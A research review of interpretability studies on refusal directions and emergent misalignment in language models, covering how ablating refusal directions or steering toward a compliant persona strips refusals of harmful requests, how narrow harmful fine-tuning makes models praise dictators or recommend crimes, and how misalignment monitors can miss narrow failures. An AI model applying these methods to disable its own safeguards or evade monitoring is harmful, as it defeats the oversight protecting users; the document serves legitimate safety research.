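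Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found the opposite order. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts on the same topic: one that a model should refuse for lack of knowledge, one that it should refuse for safety, and an answerable version of each. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had peak cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. A shared pool of benign prompts could not have inflated these figures, because each kind of refusal had its own controls. The peak came a quarter to halfway through the network, and a component specific to each kind of refusal became prominent only in the last layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds.

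An early shared variable would be evidence for a general concept rather than a late switch, but matching the requests in pairs may have created some of the similarity. A typical pair asks for the phone number of a real private person and of a fictional one. Both requests touch on privacy, so the knowledge refusals may have been partly safety refusals. Son and colleagues also steered with the directions but did not ablate them, so they did not show that both kinds of refusal need the common part.

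Linear probes trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but those trained on knowledge refusals classified safety refusals with only 58 to 63 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50. Son and colleagues take this to mean that safety refusals depend more on the shared component. The probes trained on knowledge refusals may instead have learned to recognise fictional names, which distinguish those refusals from their controls but don't help identify safety refusals.

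### Refusals that survive a working ablation

Over-refusals are refusals of legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. They provide another test of a direction that mediates refusals of harmful requests. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, ablated such a direction in Llama-3.1 8B, which reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent but reduced over-refusals by less. The average direction for over-refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests, and it varied between tasks.

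Maskey and colleagues conclude that over-refusal depends on the task and needs task-specific interventions. But a single switch would also produce partial transfer if the ablated direction mixed that switch with harm and register, as in the earlier three-feature example.

Ablating a direction can also stop one kind of refusal and have little effect on another. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, computed a safety direction in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Ablating it stopped refusals of harmful requests, even with an added instruction to refuse them. It had little effect when the instruction was to refuse every request, including harmless questions such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion.

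This is evidence against both a general concept and a universal switch along that direction, since either should affect refusals that follow from an instruction. A switch could still exist nearer the output, because Wang and colleagues ablated only the middle third of the network. They also computed up to five directions from the instructed refusals themselves, but ablating these did not give reliable control either. However, those directions came from the last token of completed replies, so they may represent the text already written more than the decision to refuse.

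All these experiments measured whether and how models refused, so they did not test whether a general concept also affects other behaviour. The closest evidence is the earlier experiment in which ablation eliminated one model's refusals but barely changed its moral judgements. That result favours a refusal switch over a general concept, although judging an action wrong is not the same as judging that a request should be refused.

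## Misalignment directions tried across separately trained models

The refusal experiments compared different kinds of prompt within a single model. Another way to test for reuse is to compute a direction in one trained model and ablate it in another. Researchers have done this mostly with emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code.

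Emergent misalignment is the strongest case for a general "misaligned" variable, because models trained on insecure code also misbehave on topics that don't appear in the code, such as dictators. If a model had an unrelated mechanism for each kind of misbehaviour, training one should not affect the others. The model might instead have a variable for the kind of author it is imitating, which the flawed code shifts towards someone careless or malicious. A control experiment supports this explanation, because most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) contrasts this explanation with one that needs no shared variable, in which the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

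Most of the studies measure misalignment in roughly the same way. The model answers open-ended questions, and a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20 per cent on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on a broader set of 48.

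### High similarity between fine-tunes of one model

Soligo, Turner and colleagues made the main claim that misalignment directions converge across separately trained models in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned copies of one model on different harmful datasets and computed a misalignment direction for each copy as a difference in means. Nadaf reports that the directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Ablating one copy's direction at every layer reduced its misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 per cent. Ablating a direction from that copy in two others trained on different data removed 90 and 78 per cent of their misalignment.

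Fine-tuning gave each copy a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. When Soligo and colleagues removed the misalignment direction from just what the adapter wrote into the residual stream, the rate fell only from 17 to 13 per cent. The adapter's output had a cosine of 0.04 with the direction, so it contained almost nothing along it, and the edit removed about 0.16 per cent of the output's squared length. Later layers presumably converted this output into a component along the direction, as expected if the direction is a bottleneck.

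All the copies started from the same model, so their similarity shows reuse across training runs but not across independently built models. The directions also came from models that were already misaligned. Soligo and colleagues hypothesized that the direction had mattered for alignment before the harmful training.

### A subspace that predates the harmful training

Nadaf tested that hypothesis on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by looking for the structure before any harmful fine-tuning. The model answered a question under a neutral system prompt, then processed the same answer twice more, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected what the model had been told about the writer and the wording of the two prompts. Nadaf repeated this for 12 questions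 each in medicine, finance, sport and code. For each domain, the four main directions of variation in these differences defined a subspace (the set of all weighted sums of those directions).

The overlap between two such subspaces is the average squared cosine of the angles between them. It equals 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average overlap across pairs of domains was 0.513, which is 657 times the expected overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078, for two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space.

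The figure of 657 times the random level is less impressive than it sounds, because in a space this large almost any contrast that recurs across domains will far exceed that level. Nadaf applied the same method to writing styles, such as formal and casual, and found an overlap of 0.801, about 1,025 times the random level. For topics, the overlap was 0.455, about 582 times the random level. The core shared by the four "reckless writer" subspaces had an overlap of only 0.18 with the equivalent core for style and 0.10 with the one for topic. This result is more informative because it shows that the structure is mostly distinct from both.

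Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while projecting the subspace out of the activations at three layers. This is directional ablation with up to four directions per layer. Nadaf switched the projection off for testing. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 27.7 per cent misaligned answers across 83 groups of questions, and fine-tuning with the projection gave 0.0 per cent. Projecting out a random subspace with the same number of dimensions gave 27.5 per cent. When the training data was reckless advice about extreme sports, the projection lowered the rate from 25.9 per cent to zero.

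In the opposite test, Nadaf added the leading direction of the subspace to the original model, with no harmful training at all. The size of the addition is a percentage of the typical length of an activation at that layer:

| Size of the addition | Misaligned answers, chosen direction | Misaligned answers, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
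| 25% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 45.4% | 0.0% |

At 30 per cent, 98 per cent of the answers were still coherent. At 50 per cent, fewer than 5 per cent were.

These experiments come closer than the earlier ones to showing that the model already had a general variable and that harmful training used it. The random control for the addition is strong because the random vector had the same length as the one it replaced. The control for the projection is weaker because removing something random is a much smaller edit than removing the direction being tested, as in Jalal-Kamali's ablation.

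A more serious difficulty is that the projection also prevented the narrow behaviour. The model gave reckless financial advice 90 per cent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, but never after fine-tuning with the projection. A model that has not learned the narrow behaviour cannot generalise from it. Nadaf points out that reckless financial advice is itself an instance of the broader disposition, so removing a shared variable should stop both. But the experiment cannot distinguish this from the loss of any ability to portray a bad character. The projection was also switched off for testing, so the fine-tuned weights were working with activations unlike those in training, which may have contributed to the loss.

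Other results suggest that the subspace is not the whole mechanism. Projecting it out of a model that was already misaligned removed only 36 per cent of the misalignment (95 per cent confidence interval: 17 to 52 per cent). Three attempts to edit the disposition out of the trained weights failed. After one of them, Nadaf extracted the subspace again and found about 97 per cent of it within the region the edit was supposed to have cleared. All three edits located the subspace in the weights in the same way, so a different method might succeed. All the experiments also used a single model.

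### Subtraction that makes misalignment worse

Steering a model away from its misalignment direction during training can make it more misaligned. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it in this way. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 24 to 50 per cent, averaged over three training runs. Steering along random directions of equal length gave rates of 15.5 to 19.4 per cent.

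Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that training overcompensated. If fitting the harmful examples requires a component of 5 along the direction and steering subtracts 4, training has to produce a component of 9. When the subtraction stops, the component is 9 instead of 5. Projection creates no such pressure because it sets the component to zero whatever the weights produce, so producing a larger one does not improve the fit. Both studies therefore indicate that the direction plays a part in harmful training, although one intervention eliminated misalignment and the other doubled it.

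### Attention heads common to three fine-tunes

A shared direction could result from different computations in each fine-tuned model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. They examined attention heads, which move information between tokens. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activation towards the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction.

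Out of 368 heads, three appeared in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If five heads were picked at random for each fine-tune, all three sets would share at least one head less than once in 1,000 tries. However, the selections were not independent, because the fine-tunes started from the same weights and Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of responses, which the medical model had written. The directions would probably have been similar even if the three kinds of training had worked differently.

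The next test replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model while it wrote its answers:

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers, no edit | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, and the figures are averages over ten random sets. The selected heads clearly contributed to misalignment, and replacing them did not make the answers less coherent. But the 144 answers in each condition came from only nine prompts, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in the medical model is 6 to 27 percentage points.

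This test does not isolate the three shared heads, because each set of five includes two others. Haseeb and Tahir tested the shared heads only on fixed responses, by measuring how much more probable a misaligned response was than an aligned one under a given model. When they replaced the three heads' outputs in one fine-tune with those from another, the replacements had between 59 and 119 per cent of the effect of the original outputs. The heads therefore seem partly interchangeable between fine-tunes, but it is uncertain whether this holds when the models write their own answers.

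### Directions that did not transfer

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenge the convergence claim with a wider range of training data. They computed misalignment directions in fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. Some of the training sets were rewrites that kept the content but changed the format. For example, they turned a piece of bad medical advice into a programming task whose solution contained the same advice.

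| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

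Format seems to matter more than harmfulness here. The direction for unpopular tastes, which are harmless, was closer to the direction for bad medical advice than the direction for the same advice written as code was. Rewriting conversational data as code, or the reverse, also changed how much misalignment the training produced, with code formats producing less and an average difference of 52.5 per cent.

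The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30 per cent, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 per cent. If both directions represented a general "misaligned" variable, ablating either one should have lowered the rate.

The insecure-code direction may still be relevant to the medical model despite the increase because, as with the clarifying questions, zero may be the wrong value to set. Suppose the component along this direction is usually −6 in the medical model, and higher values make misaligned answers more likely. Ablation would then raise the component to 0 and increase misalignment, even though both models use it in the same way. Setting the component to its value in the original model, instead of zero, would test this explanation. Ablating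 random directions would show whether other edits to the medical model have a similar effect.

Drake and Eberstadt found a milder failure of transfer in Qwen2.5-32B. Ablating the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent, but ablating a direction from a model trained on insecure code did not reduce the rate. Both studies, using different base models, found that an insecure-code direction could not substitute for a medical one.

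Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment differs from adopting a generally evil character. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, prompts tended to elicit more harmful answers when their activations in the original model were closer to those of the training prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations before fine-tuning predicted alignment scores afterwards. These results do not rule out a shared variable, because prompts close to the training data may activate it more strongly.

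For comparison, Li and colleagues instructed the original models to behave in an evil way. The correlation between distance and harmfulness then averaged only −0.08 across four models, but it ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. Olmo's value is almost the same as the −0.65 for its fine-tuned version, so in Olmo, at least, the pattern does not distinguish fine-tuning from an instruction to act as an evil character.

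### Whether the findings conflict

Differences in training data account for much of the disagreement. Haseeb and Tahir's three fine-tunes were all trained on advice questions and answers, as were the two in which Nadaf prevented misalignment. Li and colleagues also found high similarity between directions from advice data, and low similarity only when one of the datasets was in code. Nadaf included code among the four domains used to extract the subspace, but did not test whether projecting out that subspace prevents misalignment from insecure code. The evidence for convergence therefore applies mainly to conversational data. Even a direction that works across such data could partly represent the form of a reply, since an average difference includes whatever else distinguishes the two sets.

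Data format does not explain everything, because Drake and Eberstadt found little similarity even between directions from advice data. They measured similarity after whitening, which rescales the activation space so that activations vary equally in every direction. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99. If activations vary 20 times as much along the first coordinate as along the others, whitening turns the vectors into (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1), and their cosine falls to 0.2. Whitening similarly lowered the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest whitened similarity, 0.27, was between insecure code and medical advice, the pair that Li and colleagues found to be almost perpendicular in Olmo.

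Noise is unlikely to explain these low values, because the insecure-code directions from separate training runs had whitened similarities of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another. The raw cosine may still better reflect what the directions do if later layers respond strongly to the high-variance coordinate. Interventions don't depend on the choice of similarity measure, so the successful transfers that Soligo and colleagues reported are better evidence of a shared variable than the cosines above 0.8.

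The results also depend on whether researchers look for one direction or a subspace. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular, but both lie in the same plane, and projecting out that plane would remove both. Two of Li and colleagues' directions could also be perpendicular and still lie within a subspace like Nadaf's. The geometric findings would then be compatible, but the claim of a single variable would be weaker, because a subspace with several dimensions can contain several separate variables. Researchers could test this directly by computing such a subspace in Olmo before fine-tuning and measuring how much of each direction lies within it.

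Ablation in models that are already misaligned gives some idea of how much of the behaviour depends on the identified structure:

| Study | What was ablated | Where | Misaligned answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | Model's own direction | One layer | 17% to 4% |
| Soligo and colleagues | Model's own direction | Every layer | 17% to 0.25% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Model's own direction | A band of layers | 21.4% to 9.8% |
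| Drake and Eberstadt | Model's own direction | Every layer | 21.4% to 3.1%, with less coherent answers |
| Nadaf | Subspace found before fine-tuning | Three layers | 27.7% to about 18% |

The studies used different questions and judges, so their rates are not directly comparable. In the two studies that varied the number of layers, ablating at every layer removed more misalignment than ablating at fewer. Layers after the edit may rebuild the component, so a partial reduction in misalignment is weak evidence of a second mechanism. This may explain Nadaf's smaller reduction, or harmful training may create routes to misbehaviour outside the original subspace.

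Nearly all the evidence for convergence comes from fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 models. Li and colleagues' similarity of 0.77 in Olmo suggests that the pattern for advice data is not peculiar to Qwen, but it does not show that the two models share a direction. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tried to transfer directions between small Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models, using a linear map fitted to their activations on the same prompts. The target behaviour was the appearance of code in replies to questions unrelated to programming, which need not involve misalignment. In six of the 12 pairings, subtracting the mapped direction reduced this behaviour by 13 to 46 replies out of 115. Random or perpendicular vectors of the same length had comparable effects, so the reductions are not evidence of a common direction.

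Low rates of misalignment make all these comparisons harder. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Nadaf's models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, while those fine-tuned on the same code presented as educational did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, which reverses the original result. Drake and Eberstadt had to exclude one of four training runs from an experiment because it produced too few misaligned answers to compute a direction. In the remaining three, adding the direction to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source produced misaligned answers 2.8 per cent of the time, against 1.1 per cent for random directions, which is evidence of a small causal effect.

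### Different behaviours behind one score

A single rate of misalignment can also make different kinds of misbehaviour look like one trait. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates could show very different mixes of these behaviours. One shared variable might still contribute to all eight, but its value alone could not predict which of them a model would show.

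*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then steered the misaligned model along an honesty direction computed before the harmful training. Two versions of the method raised the honesty score to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent, well above the original model's, but misaligned answers fell only to 24.2 and 20.8 per cent. The honesty direction still worked after the harmful training, so the fine-tuned model had kept at least some of the original structure. The remaining misalignment suggests that dishonesty and misalignment are not the same variable, because if they were, steering that more than restored honesty should have eliminated the misalignment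 too.

Some misalignment does not appear in the general score. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on acceptable examples of choosing by sex, such as selecting animals for breeding. The models then applied the same reasoning to people. The share of misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4 per cent to between 29 and 51 per cent on questions about gender equality, but stayed below 2 per cent on the usual eight questions. Training on acceptable data about privacy and physical safety produced similarly narrow failures. A monitor built on a general misalignment direction could therefore miss a model that gives discriminatory advice in about half of its answers on one subject.

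## What is computed before the signal reaches the direction

A direction can control whether the model refuses many kinds of request even if the model recognises those requests elsewhere. If the direction is a bottleneck, the recognition happens earlier in the network and could depend on one general concept of harm or on many narrow ones.

### One score fed by many detectors

Suppose a network contains detectors for harmful requests. Detector k has an output d_k(x), which is 1 if the prompt x contains the kind of harm it responds to and 0 if not. The network multiplies each output by a weight w_k and adds up the results:

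s = Σ_k w_k d_k(x)

It writes this score along one direction in the residual stream and refuses if s is above 6.

One network of this kind might have a single detector, with a weight of 10, that responds to any harmful request. Another might have a thousand detectors, also with weights of 10, that each respond to one narrow topic, such as phishing emails or forged banknotes. If every harmful test prompt sets off exactly one detector, then s is 10 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones in both networks, so the difference in means is the same. In both networks, ablating the direction sets s to 0 and stops every refusal, and adding 10 to s makes the network refuse harmless requests.

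Ablation and steering therefore cannot distinguish the two networks. The networks behave differently only when something changes upstream of the score. Given a request involving a new kind of harm, the network with the general detector refuses, while the one with a thousand narrow detectors answers. Disabling one detector stops all refusals in the first network but only those on one topic in the second.

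*Refusal mechanisms*, a 2023 post about Llama 2 7B, gives a real example of how removing some inputs can fail to stop a refusal when removing the score succeeds. The experiments used 16 requests for instructions on making something harmful and 16 on making something harmless, such as a pie. Copying the outputs of six attention heads from a harmful run into the pie request made the model warn about illegal ingredients, and doubling those outputs made it refuse. But the experimenters report in the comments that ablating the same six heads on a harmful request did not stop the refusal. Subtracting the heads' shared direction from the residual stream did. In terms of the toy model, the six detectors were enough to push the score over the threshold, and other detectors could also do this without them, but all of them acted through the score.

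### Early features that raise the score

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for the detectors themselves in Gemma-2 2B. They wrote three harmless prompts close to the border between an answer and a refusal, asking how to hug a person, how to test a new bacterium in a laboratory and how to get a client to pay. For each prompt, they calculated how small changes to the activations at layer 5 would affect the component along the refusal direction at layer 15, then picked out the sparse autoencoder latents at layer 5 that would raise this component the most.

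The top latents depended on the prompt. They included sexual content and domination for the hugging prompt, death and infectious disease for the bacterium prompt, and scams for the payment prompt. Adding one of these latents to the prompt's tokens typically made Gemma refuse for a reason that matched the latent. With the scam latent, for example, it declined to explain how to scam people. Some latents would lower the component instead, which corresponds to a negative weight in the toy model. For the hugging prompt, these included greetings, farewells and social gestures.

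This looks like a collection of narrow detectors, but a general concept could still lie between layers 5 and 15. Detectors for sexual content, disease and scams might all feed one variable for harm, which then feeds the refusal direction. The matching reasons are also weak evidence, as in the earlier yoga example. Gemma gave a fitting reason, that a hug requires consent, even when researchers caused the refusal by adding the refusal direction.

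### Harm at one token, refusal at another

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last formatting token the chat template adds after it, in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Both positions can contain information about the whole request.

Harm and refusal usually go together, so Zhao and colleagues focused on harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At each position, they computed the average activation for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones, and checked which average these exceptions were closer to. At the last request token, the exceptions were closer to the average for requests that matched them in harmfulness. At the last template token, they were closer to the average for requests that matched them in whether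 the model refused, although in Llama 2 this appeared only in later layers.

The models also refused less often when the prompt lacked the template tokens. Without them, Llama 3 refused 59 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 96 per cent with them. This suggests that much of the refusal signal forms on those tokens. But a prompt with no marker for the start of the reply is also unfamiliar input for a chat model, which could affect refusals in other ways.

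Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction as a difference in means at the last request token, and a refusal direction in the same way at the last template token. In Llama 2, the two had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. This is weak evidence that they represent different variables, because attention can copy a variable from one token to another and write it along a perpendicular direction there.

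Ordinary steering also does not show whether a model refuses because it now treats the request as harmful or because the edit triggers the refusal directly. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94 per cent of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100 per cent. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

### The reply-inversion task

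To separate these explanations, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing call for opposite words:

1. The researchers take a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room.
2. They append a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with the instruction to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. Without any edit, the model answers "No", which is also a word of refusal.
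4. They add one of the two directions and check whether the answer changes.

If the added direction represents harm, the model should switch to "Certainly". If it is a command to refuse, the model should continue to answer "No". The researchers also subtracted the directions and repeated the task with harmful requests, for which the unedited answer is "Certainly". These were the results in Qwen2:

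| Request | Edit | Answer without the edit | Answer favoured by the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | No | No |
| Harmless | Refusal direction subtracted | No | Certainly |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | Certainly | Certainly |

An unchanged answer is weak evidence, because a vector with no effect would also leave it unchanged. Subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless request is more informative. If the direction represented harm, this edit would make the request seem even safer, and the answer would still be "No". Instead, the answer shifted towards "Certainly", as one would expect if the direction pushes the model towards or away from words of refusal.

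Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the appended question. They added the refusal direction to every input token, including the template, because it had almost no effect when added to the request alone. Part of the contrast may therefore come from the choice of tokens. But that choice cannot easily explain why subtracting the refusal direction pushed the answer towards "Certainly", since that edit included the template tokens, where the direction came from.

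Other wordings of the question gave similar results, as did Llama 3. The model therefore seems to reuse the harmfulness direction, which affects both whether it refuses and what it answers when asked about harm. The refusal direction seems to affect mainly refusal. Arditi and colleagues also computed their directions from the template tokens, so the direction behind their single-direction finding is probably closer to a command than to a concept of harm.

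### Harmfulness by category

The harmfulness direction is not fully general either. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for its refusal direction. As with the 11 sets of refusals, much of the 0.6 similarity could come from a shared pool of harmless prompts, so it is modest evidence of a common component.

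Steering gave a clearer result. The researchers took harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence and subtracted the harmfulness direction from various categories in the reply-inversion task:

| Source of the subtracted direction | Requests that Qwen2 then judged harmless |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

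Qwen2 seems to be between the two toy networks. Its categories of harm are partly separate, but some overlap enough that one category's direction works for another. The refusal directions are much more alike, as they would be if several detectors fed one score. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) found evidence of still narrower detectors. According to Zhao and colleagues, it separated harmfulness latents from refusal latents, and the harmfulness latents often corresponded to particular dangerous words in the prompt.

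### Which parts of the network write the direction

If a model recognises harm in the request's tokens and forms a refusal signal at the template tokens, attention has to connect the two, because no other part of a transformer moves information between tokens. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) traces which parts of four models contribute to the signal. It treats each layer's attention heads as one block and the layer's MLP as another, and removes the refusal direction from the outputs of selected blocks instead of from the residual stream.

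The researchers started with a selection of all the blocks upstream of the layer the direction came from. They then dropped the block that mattered least, one at a time, and stopped when dropping another would have noticeably weakened the effect on refusal. The table shows how many blocks remained and how much of the full effect those blocks reproduced. The last column gives the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful reply when they edited only the blocks outside the selection.

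| Model | Upstream blocks selected | Share of the full effect | Harmful replies, other blocks edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 88% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 38% | 97% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% | 101% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 28% | 91% | 34.6% |

In Gemma and Phi-4, the selected blocks account for nearly all of the effect. In Mistral and Qwen3, the other blocks can also produce part of it, which Siu and colleagues interpret as greater redundancy. They leave open whether the redundancy results from architecture, training or model size.

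A threshold could explain some of this without a separate mechanism. The selected blocks wrote only 50 to 63 per cent of the difference in means, and many small contributions from other blocks made up the rest. Suppose the score is 10, the threshold is 6 and the selected blocks supply 60 per cent of the score. Removing their contribution leaves 4, so the model stops refusing. Removing the other blocks' contribution leaves 6, exactly the threshold, so whether the model still refuses depends on small differences between prompts. With or without a threshold, the redundancy is among the blocks that write along the direction. The experiment included only such blocks, so it could not reveal a mechanism that bypasses the direction.

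Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions in all four models, which fits the idea that information about harm travels from the request to the template. MLP blocks made smaller contributions across many layers, and two MLP blocks in Qwen3 wrote against the direction on average.

The number of detectors cannot be inferred from the number of blocks. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so one block could hold hundreds of detectors, or several blocks could together form a single detector. A block's output along the refusal direction may also have nothing to do with refusal. When Siu and colleagues removed the direction from every upstream block, accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by less than 2 percentage points in three of the models but by 22 points in Phi-4 Mini, so in that model the direction evidently affects much more than refusals.

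### How later layers use the signal

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied what happens after the signal reaches the direction. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B with refusal vectors and traced the effect through the connections between later parts of each network. About 10 per cent of the connections were enough to recover 85 per cent of the effect on the models' choice of words.

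An attention head calculates scores that determine which earlier tokens it reads from, and values that determine what it copies from them. Cheng and colleagues tested the two separately by holding one at its unsteered level while they steered the model. Holding the scores fixed reduced the effect of steering by an average of 8.8 per cent, and holding the values fixed reduced it by 64 per cent. The steering vectors therefore mainly changed what the heads copied and had little effect on where they read from.

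Ordinary refusals may depend more on attention scores than steered refusals do. The researchers added the vector at every token, so a head could read it wherever it attended. In an unsteered model, heads may have to attend to the relevant words of the request before they can pass on anything about harm.

The experiment also shows that vectors with low cosine similarity can act through the same later circuit. In Gemma and Llama, the researchers compared a difference-in-means vector with two trained vectors. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the connections that mattered for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others. Random sets of connections twice as large recovered less than 10 per cent of the effect.

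Cheng and colleagues also translated the heads' responses to the vectors into words. One head in Gemma consistently produced synonyms of "forbidden", while others produced words for harm. They selected the words they show from longer lists, but the mixture suggests that harm and refusal may be less separate after the bottleneck than the reply-inversion task implies.

Khindkar and Povarova found that a refusal direction in Gemma-2 9B affects the reason the model gives for refusing, which a single score could not do even if it determined whether the model refuses. They took ten questions about the model's own instructions, which it normally declined to answer, and added the direction for harmful requests. The model still refused most of them, but its use of safety vocabulary rose from 2.6 to 10.4 expressions per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same length gave rates of 1.1 to 2.2. Some of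 the increase reflects more formulaic refusals, because the list of expressions included phrases such as "I cannot provide".

The refusal signal therefore seems to be accompanied by some information about the reason for refusing. The long tail of category-specific refusal latents also suggests this. The kind of information changes with depth. At layer 9, Khindkar and Povarova's top latents for harmful requests concerned things like step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while at layer 31 they concerned apologies and safety warnings.

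### The effect of persona on refusal

In the toy model, refusal depends only on the score. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) argue that refusal in real models also depends on the model's persona. They computed a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting prompts that described the model as compliant with prompts that described it as the opposite. Adding this direction reduced the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69 to 32 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B.

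Persona steering reduced refusals in Llama, but 56 per cent of the steered replies were degenerate, which includes incoherent text, and 42 per cent complied with the request. Much of the fall in refusals may therefore reflect damage to the model's ability to write.

Zhong and Li then tried to restore refusals by projecting the persona direction out again. Doing this at the layer where they had added it raised Llama's refusal rate to 96.8 per cent, but that only undoes the addition. For a more informative test, they projected it out two layers later, after the network had some chance to respond. The refusal rate was then 85.9 per cent, while projecting out a random direction at the same layer left it at 1.6 per cent. Projecting out the persona direction four layers after the addition brought the refusal rate to only 49.8 per cent, presumably because the addition's effects had spread to other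 directions.

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts as a gate: the model still computes the refusal signal but does not express it. They rule out direct cancellation because the persona and refusal directions had cosine similarities of only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But a long vector can cancel a signal even at a low cosine. Suppose the component along the refusal direction is 8 and the threshold for refusal is 6. Adding a persona vector of length 20 with a cosine of −0.18 subtracts 3.6 and leaves 4.4, too little for a refusal. Projecting out the persona direction afterwards would remove the whole persona vector, including the part that opposed refusal, and the refusal would return.

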